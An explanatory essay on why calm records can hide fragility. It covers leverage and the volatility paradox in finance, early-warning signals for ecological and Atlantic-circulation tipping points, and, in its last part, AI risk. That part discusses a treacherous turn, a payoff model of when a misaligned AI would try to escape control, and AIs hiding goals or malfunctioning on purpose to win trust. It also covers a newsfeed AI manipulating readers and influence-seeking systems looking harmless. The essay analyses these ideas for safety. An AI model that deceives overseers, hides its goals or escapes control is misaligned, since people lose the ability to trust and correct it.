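The volatility paradox is the finding that crisis risk persists, and may grow, when exogenous risk is low, because investors respond to low risk by taking on more leverage. Its best-known source is a 2014 model by Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov, in which investors look ahead and know that crises can happen.

*A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, by Brunnermeier and Sannikov, describes an economy of experts and households. Experts, who stand for banks and the businesses they finance, use capital such as machines and buildings more productively than households do. In the main numerical example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output a year for an expert and 0.07 for a household. Experts borrow from households to buy more capital but cannot sell them shares, so losses fall on the experts' own wealth.

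The state of the economy depends on one number, the experts' wealth as a share of the value of all capital. When the share is high, experts own all the capital and its price is high. When experts have lost so much that they must sell capital to households, its price drops because households produce less with it. A unit of capital would be worth 1.2 if experts could always hold it and 0.8 if households had to hold it forever.

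In good times, experts make profits and their share grows. They are less patient than households, so once they feel safe enough, they pay out and spend further profits instead of building a bigger cushion. The economy tends to settle at this point. Small losses there reduce the payouts, nobody has to sell, and endogenous risk is zero. Someone measuring price volatility would detect only the exogenous risk and learn nothing directly about the size of the cushion.

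A run of bad shocks uses up the cushion. Experts sell capital to households, the price falls, and the fall reduces the experts' wealth again. Households do not rush to buy at the lower price, because recovery is uncertain and the price might keep falling towards 0.8. The economy may then be stuck for a long time with much of its capital held by people who use it badly.

What happens if the outside world becomes safer? Experts feel comfortable with a smaller cushion and start paying out sooner. With exogenous risk of 10%, they stop saving once they own 47% of total wealth, which implies leverage of about 2.1. With exogenous risk of 1% they stop at 16%, or leverage of 6.4, and with 0.1% they stop at 10%, or leverage of 10. Brunnermeier and Sannikov calculated how often crises would then occur and how severe they would be:

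| Exogenous risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.36% | 6.33% |
| Maximum ratio of endogenous to exogenous risk | 0.66 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 63.2 |
| Time in crisis (households hold some capital) | 14.16% | 6.8% | 3.35% | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| Time in deep crisis (households hold more than half) | 6.74% | 2.15% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
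| Expected time from normal conditions to crisis | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

The times in the last row are in years if the model's 5% interest rate is an annual one.

### Crises that do not disappear

The most striking result is in the first row, where exogenous risk falls by a factor of 100 but the worst endogenous risk hardly changes. A regulator who assumed that turmoil falls in proportion to outside risk would badly underestimate it.

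As exogenous risk falls from 10% to 1% in the table, the share of time in crisis drops from 14.16% to 3.35%, and deep crises become much rarer still. The table therefore does not support, as a general rule, the claim that calm makes crises more frequent, which is how people often interpret the volatility paradox. The drop is smaller than it would be if crises came only from outside shocks. Below 1% the improvement stops, and the economy continues to spend about 3% of its time in crisis however small the outside shocks become.

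The last row complicates this reading. From normal conditions, the expected wait for a crisis lengthens from 24.2 to 31.8 as exogenous risk falls from 10% to 5%. It then shortens as risk falls further, slowly at first, and is 3.1 at 0.1%. Since the share of time in crisis stays about the same at these very low levels of risk, the crises are probably more frequent but shorter. The stronger claim therefore holds for one measure in one part of the table. However, a real economy may never be that quiet, and the model was not meant to fit the data closely.

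The wording of the claim changed before publication. In the abstract of a February 2011 draft, Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2011) wrote that low exogenous risk leads experts to take on more leverage, making the system "more prone to systemic volatility spikes". In the published abstract, they wrote instead that endogenous risk "persists in crisis even for very low levels of exogenous risk", and attributed it to the illiquidity of assets, which the draft's abstract did not mention. They kept some of the stronger idea in the published introduction, where they still describe low-risk environments as "conducive to greater buildup of systemic risk" and add that lower exogenous risk *can* produce more extreme spikes. In a variant with more cautious investors, the spike in volatility is higher at 5% exogenous risk than at 10%. In the main example the difference is tiny, 6.69% against 6.64%.

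The model also doesn't match the bank data on leverage. In the model, the experts' leverage rises as a crisis deepens, because their losses reduce their wealth faster than they sell assets, but Adrian and Shin found that the big American firms' leverage fell sharply in late 2008. Adrian and Boyarchenko's *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (2012) presents a model closer to that evidence, in which financial firms can borrow less when volatility is high. They found that periods of low volatility tend to go with rising leverage and a greater risk of systemic failure later on, which is closer to the popular version of the paradox. They also found that financial firms make household consumption steadier in normal times but bring occasional crises.

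The two models therefore support somewhat different claims, and the choice between them depends partly on how lenders behave. Neither can be used to determine how often quiet periods have preceded crises, which requires historical data.

### What the mechanism depends on

In all these models, low measured risk creates danger only if somebody responds to it. Aymanns and Farmer's bank caused no cycle of booms and crashes when it ignored its risk estimates and let its leverage drift. The effect also depends on cheap borrowing. In another version of their model, Brunnermeier and Sannikov raised the cost of borrowing by one percentage point for each unit of leverage above 1. Experts then held about 71% of total wealth and kept their leverage near 1.4 whether exogenous risk was 10% or 0.01%, so lower exogenous risk no longer led them to borrow much more.

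Useful inventions can make a financial system more fragile. If experts can insure one another against their individual losses, for example by pooling mortgages into securities, lenders face fewer defaults and charge less. In the model, experts respond by borrowing more and keeping smaller cushions. Each expert then faces less individual risk, but all are more exposed to a shock that hits everyone.

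Low measured risk creates danger only when cushions against losses are thin enough for an ordinary loss to force sales. In the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, funds that could not borrow never had to sell into a falling market, and they made prices steadier.

Finally, the assets have to be hard to sell at a good price. When Brunnermeier and Sannikov made households less productive, so that capital was worth less to the only available buyers, maximum endogenous risk rose significantly, whereas changing exogenous risk had barely affected it. If households could use capital as well as experts do, experts could sell to them without pushing the price down, and the spiral would never start.

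The spiral would also stop if everyone held on to their assets. Thurner and colleagues note that falling prices would not cause further sales in their model if funds never sold while the price was falling, and if a fund that failed gave its shares to the bank instead of selling them. When the hedge funds run by Bear Stearns collapsed, a bank kept a failed fund's assets after trying to sell them and finding almost no buyers.

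These conditions also arise outside banking. People who build houses behind a new levee are responding to a lower measured risk, and they cannot easily move the houses when the water rises. But if a good record does not lead anyone to take on more exposure, this theory gives no reason to find it alarming.

The crashes also hurt people who did not respond to the calm. In Aymanns and Farmer's simulation, the noise trader never borrowed but still lost a substantial part of its wealth in each crash because it owned the same stocks as the bank.

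## The case that the right indicators give warning

In Aymanns and Farmer's simulated market, the bank's estimate of risk was lowest just before each crash, so its target leverage was highest then. Someone who watched leverage instead of volatility would have seen that the market was fragile. Many researchers think that systems that collapse suddenly usually change in measurable ways beforehand, and that the people monitoring them miss the changes because they are watching the wrong figure.

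Those who think the right indicators give warning propose two approaches. One is to measure vulnerability directly, through indicators such as bank leverage, credit growth or, more tentatively, measurements taken inside AI models. This requires already knowing what makes the system fragile. The other is to measure how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, which might work even if nobody knows why it is becoming fragile.

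### How a tipping point works

The best-known statement of the recovery approach is *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues. One of their examples is a harvested population, such as fish in a lake. If X is the size of the population and c is the harvest rate, the population changes at the rate

X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1).

Here X(1 − X/10) is natural growth, which stops when the population reaches 10, and the rest is the catch. The population settles where growth and catch are equal. Solving the equation for four harvest rates gives these results:

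| Harvest rate | Population | Catch | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by half | Share of the disturbance left after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 1.96 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.43 | 3.6 | 0.83 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 18 | 0.96 |

A manager who watched only the total catch would see its highest value yet at a harvest rate of 2.6. If the rate then rises to 2.61, the population falls to 0.44 and the catch to 0.42. Returning the rate to 2.5 does not restore the population, which recovers only once the rate drops below about 1.8.

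Mathematicians call this kind of tipping point a fold bifurcation. At harvest rates between about 1.8 and 2.6, the lake can support either a large population or a small one, with a dividing line between them. A population above the line returns to the large size, and one below it shrinks to the small size. As the harvest rate rises, the large population and the dividing line move closer together. At the tipping point they meet, and the large population is no longer possible.

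Close to that point, growth barely exceeds the catch after a dip, so the population recovers slowly. This is called critical slowing down. According to Scheffer and colleagues, it occurs in any continuous model that approaches a fold, and it usually begins far from the tipping point. In the table, the population takes 20 times as long to recover halfway at a harvest rate of 2.6 as at 1.0, but it is only 44% smaller.

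### Why fluctuations grow

Few people can disturb an ecosystem on purpose and time its recovery, but weather and other accidents disturb it constantly. Suppose that at each step, the system's deviation from its normal state is a fraction *a* of the previous deviation plus a random shock with variance s². Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V must satisfy V = a²V + s², so

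V = s²/(1 − a²).

The variance is 1.33 times s² when *a* is 0.5, 5.3 times when *a* is 0.9, and 50 times when *a* is 0.99. It rises because shocks fade more slowly, so the effects of more old shocks pile up. Half of each shock is gone after one step when *a* is 0.5, but this takes 69 steps when *a* is 0.99. The fraction *a* is also the series' autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before it. Someone monitoring the series can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation without knowing the biology of the fish.

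Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments on lasers and nerve cells that confirmed the slowdown at a bifurcation. They also cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The variance of electrical activity in the brain can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

However, the statistics require a lot of data. With 50 yearly observations, the standard error of an estimate of *a* is about 0.12 when the true value is 0.5. A rise in the estimate from 0.5 in one 50-year period to 0.7 in the next could easily be due to chance.

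### An experiment on a whole lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory by causing a transition in a real lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which contained only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had about 1,300 young bass. The researchers left a nearby lake, where bass already dominated, unaltered for comparison. For three summers they monitored the fish and plankton in both lakes and used floating sensors to measure chlorophyll, an indicator of the amount of algae, every five minutes.

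In July 2009, disturbances to the chlorophyll level in the altered lake almost stopped fading, and the variance rose well above that of the comparison lake. Both signals returned early in the 2010 season. The food web finished changing around mid-August 2010, when the two lakes had become similar, more than a year after the first warning.

This is good evidence that the signals can appear in a real ecosystem, but the warning came less early than it sounds. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and the researchers did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped it. They had also chosen nearly ideal conditions, with a slow change, very frequent measurements and a comparison lake, and they knew what to expect from a model of the same lake. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*,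 Carpenter acknowledged that such intensive monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Collapses without a precursor

A large enough shock can push a system over the dividing line even if the system has not weakened. Recovery stays as fast as ever until the shock, so there is no slowdown to detect. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in 2010 that this explains the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age that are recorded in Greenland's ice. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, pooled the events, found weak warning signals and concluded that a tipping point was the better explanation. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) partly supports Ditlevsen and Johnsen, concluding that chance helped cause the warmings, though variability did rise before several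 of them.

Past collapses can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Among those 266, rising variance and autocorrelation were more common than in the simulations as a whole. A population that drifts to the threshold for collapse has to take many steps in the same direction, and such a run looks like the slowing down expected near a tipping point. Researchers who search historical records for collapses and then check for signals will therefore overestimate how often the signals work, because they leave out the systems that did not collapse.

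Experiments like the one on the lake avoid this bias because the researchers choose the system before they know what will happen to it. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a fold and got no false alarms in the 266 cases, but they cautioned that such models may also be subject to the bias.

False alarms matter more if tipping points are rare. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large review of field data in which researchers could rarely detect threshold-like responses. Suppose that one lake in 20 is approaching a tipping point, and that variance rises in 80% of those lakes and 20% of the others. A lake with rising variance then has only a 17% chance of being close to tipping.

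A third problem is speed. Slowing-down theory assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to stay near its equilibrium. If they change quickly, a system can collapse at a level of stress it would have survived had the stress built up gradually. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, ran 10,000 simulations of a simple system that was pushed quickly through a fold. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the system had passed the tipping point.

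### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

All of these problems arise with the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Its currents carry warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser, so if the circulation weakens and brings less salt north, it may weaken further. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder.

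Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in the preprint *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute, after subtracting twice the global average change to allow for global warming. Variance and autocorrelation rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there. Assuming the circulation was moving towards a fold at a steady pace, they estimated that it would reach the tipping point in 2057, with a 95% confidence interval of 2034 to 2128.

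Even if the model is right, it leaves a fairly short period for warning. With 50 years of data in each estimate, the rise in variance is too small to detect reliably until about 47 years before the tipping point. In the last 16 years or so, a chance jump may well happen before the tipping point is reached.

Critics doubt that surface temperature is a good substitute. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model in which water sinks in two northern regions. In one scenario, the whole circulation collapsed while the flow to one of the regions gave no warning. In real ocean data, variability rises in some places and falls in others nearby, so a monitor who chooses the places where it rises could find a warning in almost any ocean.

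Other researchers have tried to measure the mechanism itself. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) bases its warning on the transport of fresh water in the Atlantic, which affects the salt feedback. This is closer to measuring leverage than volatility. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also concludes that the danger is growing. However, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened.

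The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different rates in a climate model. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the Atlantic overturning circulation survived 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the recent real rate of 2.6, it began to collapse at about 2°C. Because the model's circulation was too stable, they had added a large amount of fresh water to its North Atlantic. With less added water, the circulation recovered in one emissions scenario where it had otherwise collapsed. The 2°C figure is therefore not a forecast, but if the result holds in the real ocean, the circulation has no single temperature threshold for collapse.

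In June 2026, 61 experts met to work out what they agreed on about the Atlantic Ocean circulation. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most expected it to weaken as the climate warms, but they disagreed about whether it had already weakened and whether it could tip under realistic emissions. They broadly agreed that statistical warnings, including critical slowing down, are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real ocean, partly because of false alarms.

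Lohmann's 2026 paper calls the difficulty a catch-22. Slowing down is attractive because a monitor can look for it without a realistic model of the system, but the monitor needs such a model to tell whether a small change or a total collapse is coming. Nobody can check the method against earlier collapses caused by human emissions, because there haven't been any.

The lack of a clear signal is still not reassuring. In *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) report that direct measurements show at most a weak decline, and that detecting a climate trend would probably take 30 to 70 years of data. They also report that the current generation of climate models shows no critical slowing down in simulations of the past. Yet the deep circulation shuts down in every one of these models that researchers have run to 2300 with the highest emissions. If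 the models are right, a quiet record today is about as likely before a shutdown as without one (a likelihood ratio close to one). Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks suspect that the models may be too unstable.

They recommend watching how the northern ocean is layered. In the models, deep mixing always stops before the circulation shuts down. The mixing collapses over 20 to 30 years, while the shutdown can take 50 to 100. Measurements of mixing could therefore give decades of notice, although by then it might be too late to prevent the shutdown. Predicting the loss of mixing is harder. The best-known threshold is a critical level of salt in the surface water, but the water usually crosses it at the same time as mixing collapses, too late to give warning.

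### Should fluctuations grow or shrink before a collapse?

Slowing-down theory and the volatility paradox support opposite interpretations of falling volatility. If a market's volatility has been falling for five years, slowing-down theory suggests that the market is moving away from a tipping point, while the paradox suggests that leverage may be building up. Scheffer and colleagues were aware of this problem, noting that volatility rises before some market upheavals but that a "volatility calm" comes before others.

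The formula for variance has room for both, because it depends on the size of the shocks as well as on how long they last. In this made-up example, the system becomes more fragile in every row after the first:

| What changes | Typical shock (s) | Share left after one step (a) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Recovery slows | 2 | 0.8 | 11.1 |
| Recovery slows and shocks shrink | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
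| Borrowers buy every small dip | 2 | 0.3 | 4.4 |

Slowing-down theory correctly predicts the direction in which variance changes if shocks stay about the same size, conditions change slowly, and the forces that restore the system weaken gradually. The harvested population meets all three requirements.

The volatility paradox instead assumes that people respond to calm by taking on more exposure and that their safety margin has a hard limit. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, smaller outside shocks lead experts to keep thinner cushions, so s falls while the system becomes more fragile. In Thurner and colleagues' simulated market, the funds' buying made small disturbances fade faster, and this restoring force stayed strong until the funds reached their borrowing limit and had to sell.

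Exceptions also occur outside finance. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems in which the range of safe states narrows and its sides become steeper. Disturbances then fade faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall before the shift.

Anyone monitoring a system therefore has to work out what kind of system it is before choosing a statistic. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of research on ecosystems, likewise treats which systems should produce a signal and how to detect it as separate questions. It helps to estimate the size of the shocks and the speed of recovery separately. If variance is falling only because shocks are smaller, as in the third row of the table, autocorrelation still shows the danger. Comparing the lake with a second one also helps, since calm weather would affect both lakes but added bass would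 affect only one.

The right indicator also depends on whether calm changes behavior. Banks may borrow more during a calm period, so anyone monitoring them should measure the borrowing itself. This concern doesn't apply to fish in a lake, which don't take more risks in response to calm.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest testing a system with disturbances too small to tip it over. This works when recovery slows gradually, but it can miss a hard limit. Suppose lenders cap two funds' leverage at 10, and one fund is at 5 and the other at 8. A 2% fall in prices forces neither to sell, so both look the same. After a 5% fall, only the fund that started at 8 exceeds the limit and has to sell. To see the difference in advance, a monitor needs to know the funds' leverage or calculate what a larger fall would do to them.

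## The treacherous turn and why a good record may show nothing

The fund with leverage of 8 looked as safe as the fund with leverage of 5, but its managers weren't trying to fool anyone. Nobody creates the calm in a leveraged market on purpose, and a supervisor who asks for the right figure will usually learn something about the risk. Some writers on AI worry about a harder case, in which a system behaves well because it knows that people are judging it by its behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) and used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the good behaviour stops.

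*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario in which a good safety record misleads people. Driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. As engineers make them smarter, accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent harm. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out, with disastrous results. In the scenario, all the data came from weak systems, which become safer as they get smarter, so it didn't show that strong systems become more dangerous.

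### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom's reasoning has five steps:

1. An AI can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, including one its makers did not want.
2. Whatever its goal, it will probably do better if it stays switched on and gains resources.
3. It understands that people are watching, and that they would shut it down or retrain it if they discovered an unwanted goal.
4. While people can still do this, behaving well is its best strategy.
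5. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has that reason to behave well.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom need to stop for fuel. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith writes that an AI company would not want a misaligned system to deal with customers or write security-critical code. A misaligned system that would benefit from those roles therefore has a reason to hide its aims. Carlsmith calls this version of the turn "strategic betrayal".

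But the turn does not require pretence. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the idea, points out that a weak agent may cooperate and trade because it can't take what it wants by force. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The AI was not pretending when it was helpful, but its helpfulness did not show what it would do with more options.

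Ben Goertzel, who works on building general AI, questions how likely the early steps are. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he objects that an AI designed and taught by people is not a random draw from all possible minds, so we can infer little about the minds people will build from the fact that a mind could have almost any goal. He adds that Bostrom never says what share of minds would seek survival and resources, which could be 10% or 0.01%. If Goertzel is right, an observer should start with a lower estimate of the danger. But his objections don't affect how much a good record should change that estimate, which depends on whether a dangerous system would reveal that it was dangerous.

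### When the system stops complying

A simple decision model shows how good behaviour could end suddenly. Suppose a system with an unwanted goal is deciding whether to try to escape human control. Its chance of success is p. It puts a value of W on winning, L on being caught and C on continuing to comply. It complies while

pW + (1 − p)L < C,

so it switches when p reaches (C − L)/(W − L). If W is 100, L is 0 and C is 20, it switches at p = 0.2.

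An attempt is worth 1 to the system when p is 0.01 and 19 when p is 0.19, so it complies fully in both cases. The fish population in the earlier example recovered more and more slowly as it approached its tipping point, but this system's conduct does not change until p passes 0.2. A safe system would also have complied throughout, so the likelihood ratio of the good record is 1. An observer who initially gave the system a 10% chance of having unwanted goals should still give it 10% after ten good years.

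The switching point depends on what the system values:

| What changes | W | L | C | Switches at p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| The system gets more out of complying | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Being caught is much worse | 100 | −100 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Complying is worth little because replacement is near | 100 | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Being caught costs the system little | 100 | 15 | 20 | 0.06 |

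In the starting case, a system that acts as soon as p passes 0.2 will fail about four times out of five, so the model alone does not predict a catastrophe without warning. That would require p to jump, for instance from 0.1 to 0.9 between one version and the next, or the system to wait for better odds. Rewards and punishments that raise the switching point to 0.6 make the system comply for longer, but when it does act, it will probably succeed. Stronger deterrence prevents some attempts, including some that would have failed and that people might have learned from.

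According to Bostrom, a system might lose little by being caught, because it may expect its programmers to replace it with a new AI that has similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, so that the engineers who investigate think they have learned something important and trust the next system more. Finding and fixing a fault normally counts in favour of outcome monitoring, but in this case it would make people more confident without making them safer.

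### Does the argument prove too much?

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God. Some philosophers argue against God's existence from suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire that nobody sees. Sceptical theists reply that humans can't judge whether the suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Critics of Bostrom propose testing an AI many times in a realistic simulated world and releasing it only if it seems benevolent. Bostrom replies that the AI may be behaving well as part of a longer-term plan that the testers can't detect. In both disputes, one side infers how things are from how they seem, and the other replies that this inference is unreliable when a far superior mind is involved.

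Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but critics of sceptical theism say that a sceptical theist cannot rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might deliberately fail hard tests to hide its abilities. If we take that suggestion seriously, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already be dangerous and waiting for a chance to act.

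Danaher considers two opposite conclusions. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and needs revising. On that view, it is like David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, applied only to AI, and careful testing is still useful. The other is that Bostrom is right, and people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has crossed the threshold. Danaher does not firmly choose either, but he thinks that in one respect scepticism is easier to defend about AI than about God, because God supposedly created everything we observe, whereas testers see an AI only in an artificial environment.

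Both conclusions treat concealment as all or nothing, but observers can be unsure how common it is. Suppose some share of systems with unwanted goals would conceal them perfectly, while each of the rest has a 50% chance of visibly slipping up in any year. Suppose also that a safe system always has a clean record. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is then:

| Share that conceal perfectly | After one clean year | After ten clean years | Highest possible |
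|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1,024 | No limit |
| 10% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However long a good record is, its likelihood ratio in favour of safety can't exceed one divided by the share of unsafe systems that hide the danger perfectly. Even if that share is only 10%, the ratio can't exceed 10, and a century of good behaviour is hardly stronger evidence than a decade.

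This answers much of Danaher's worry about existing machines. Watson could not plan around its testers, so the share for systems like it was almost zero, and their records counted as evidence in the ordinary way. His objection works well against anyone who would put the share at 100% for every AI, but it does not show that the share is low for a system that understands how people are testing it.

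### The sordid stumble

A system probably has to deceive people badly before it can deceive them well. The "sordid stumble" is the idea that an AI without human values will therefore give itself away before it learns to fake them.

The idea grew out of Goertzel's criticism of Bostrom. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel considers an AI that grows from below human level to human level while people teach it their values through many real interactions. He argues that if the AI has little computing power to spare, it will find adopting those values much easier than faking them, because lies quickly become complicated to maintain. He adds that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. Goertzel allows that his argument may be truer of some AI designs than others, and he limits it to systems up to about human level, so it is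 less reassuring about the much more capable systems that worry Bostrom.

Richard Loosemore, who partly inspired Goertzel's essay, argues that an AI that put everyone on a dopamine drip when told to maximise human happiness would have failed much simpler tests long before. It might, for instance, have written a sonnet when asked to stack some blocks. His argument is a good reply to the fear that an AI will badly misunderstand its instructions, but it works less well against Bostrom's scenario, where the AI understands what people want and pursues something else.

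Suppose 70% of systems with unwanted goals would be visibly dishonest early on. A clean early record then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and an observer who started at even odds should put the chance that the system is safe at 77%. Almost all of this evidence comes from the early period, because further good years add nothing once a system can lie well. People who began watching only after that point would have missed most of the evidence.

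*An Increasingly Manipulative Newsfeed*, a post co-written by Stuart Armstrong, warns in a footnote that it would be disastrous to restart and adjust the AI after every alarm until the alarms stopped. If nine out of ten systems produced by a training method have unwanted goals, and 30% of those go undetected, a system that raises no alarm has only a 27% chance of being safe. The adjustments may lower that chance further by teaching systems to avoid triggering the alarm. The number of failed attempts is therefore also evidence, which a company omits if it shows outsiders only its final, clean test results.

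The post mainly argues that a system may never stumble at all. In its example, a company promises an unbiased newsfeed and trains an AI on readers' labels of which stories seem biased. The AI is rewarded for stories that readers *call* unbiased, so it learns to appear fair from the start, even while it is quite stupid. It might discover that including one obviously slanted story among twenty others makes some readers rate the rest as unbiased. It could then learn which stories shift which readers' beliefs, and eventually work out a strategy for each type of person.

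The newsfeed AI never starts to lie, so there is no clumsy first attempt to catch. Its ratings improve as it becomes more manipulative, which could push the likelihood ratio of a good rating below 1. One reader of the post replied that developers could put the AI in a toy world whose simulated people are easy to manipulate, to see what it does. That would expose the newsfeed AI, which isn't hiding anything, but an AI that recognised the toy world as a test would still have a reason to behave well. Goertzel similarly suggested experimenting on AIs below human level to learn when treacherous turns occur, because he could not rule them out but saw no reason to think them especially likely.

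### Systems that cannot afford to wait

A perfectly patient system would wait until it was almost certain to win. But developers often replace AI models, and a model may expect its successor to have different goals. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success today and will have a 50% chance in a year if it is still running. Success is worth 100, and being caught or replaced is worth nothing. Trying today is then worth 20, and waiting is worth 50 times the chance that it will still be running. The model should wait if its chance of being replaced is below 60% and act now if the chance is higher. An attempt now would fail 80% of the time, and the failure would probably be visible.

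Overconfidence also leads to early failures. If many systems estimate their own chances of success and some are badly wrong, those that overestimate the most will tend to act first. Under the model's starting values, a system that believes it has a 25% chance but really has a 2% chance would act, and would almost certainly fail.

If half of all systems with unwanted goals revealed themselves this way in each generation, one generation without an incident would double the odds of safety. Five such generations would multiply the odds by 32, but only if they were independent. That is doubtful, because companies tend to train successive models by similar methods, and a model that expects its successor to share its goals has less reason to hurry. Early attempts are still the best reason to expect some warning from a system that plans strategically, but such a system would make them only if it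 felt pressed for time.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people have to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Researchers can run any number of experiments on weaker systems, but their methods must work on a stronger one in conditions they could not test. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that existential risks call for prevention because nobody can learn from such a failure.

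This problem would exist even if no AI ever hid anything. A safety method could work reliably on every system before the critical one, then fail on that one because it is different.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to an earlier version of the argument in a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before it. Much of the dispute is about how closely weaker systems resemble the critical one. Suppose a safety method that would fail at the critical level also has a 50% chance of failing visibly at each lower level of capability. The likelihood ratio is 32 if progress is gradual and the method passes at five lower levels, but only 2 if capability jumps from one tested level straight to the critical one. OpenAI's case for releasing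 systems in stages also relies on progress being gradual.

Gradual progress is not enough if the systems conceal their goals. A method that produces systems that behave well while hiding their goals would pass at all five levels, so the ratio would again be 1. Christiano's reply is most convincing for failures that weaker systems have no reason to hide, such as a training method becoming less reliable as tasks get longer.

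### Many ordinary systems failing together

Christiano also doubts that the most likely catastrophe is a single powerful AI taking its makers by surprise. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes humans slowly losing influence, and then many systems that had been working well suddenly breaking down.

The breakdown begins with how developers train AI. They search through a huge number of policies, or ways of responding to situations, and keep those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake may score well because doing the task properly is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how common such policies would be. Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes policies gradually, so it might produce roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking is sophisticated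 enough to raise a policy's score.

In Christiano's story, the results are good for a while. Influence-seeking systems provide useful services, give reasonable advice, and try to look as harmless as possible. The story involves some deception, but no single deceiver plans the catastrophe. Occasionally a system fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people notice and respond. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure, and without a clear warning they may not agree to pay for expensive precautions.

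Correction also changes which systems remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems seek influence, and 80 of those are clumsy enough for people to catch and remove. The share of influence-seekers falls from 10% to about 2%, a real improvement. But the 20 that remain are the ones best at looking harmless, so the now spotless record provides almost no information about them.

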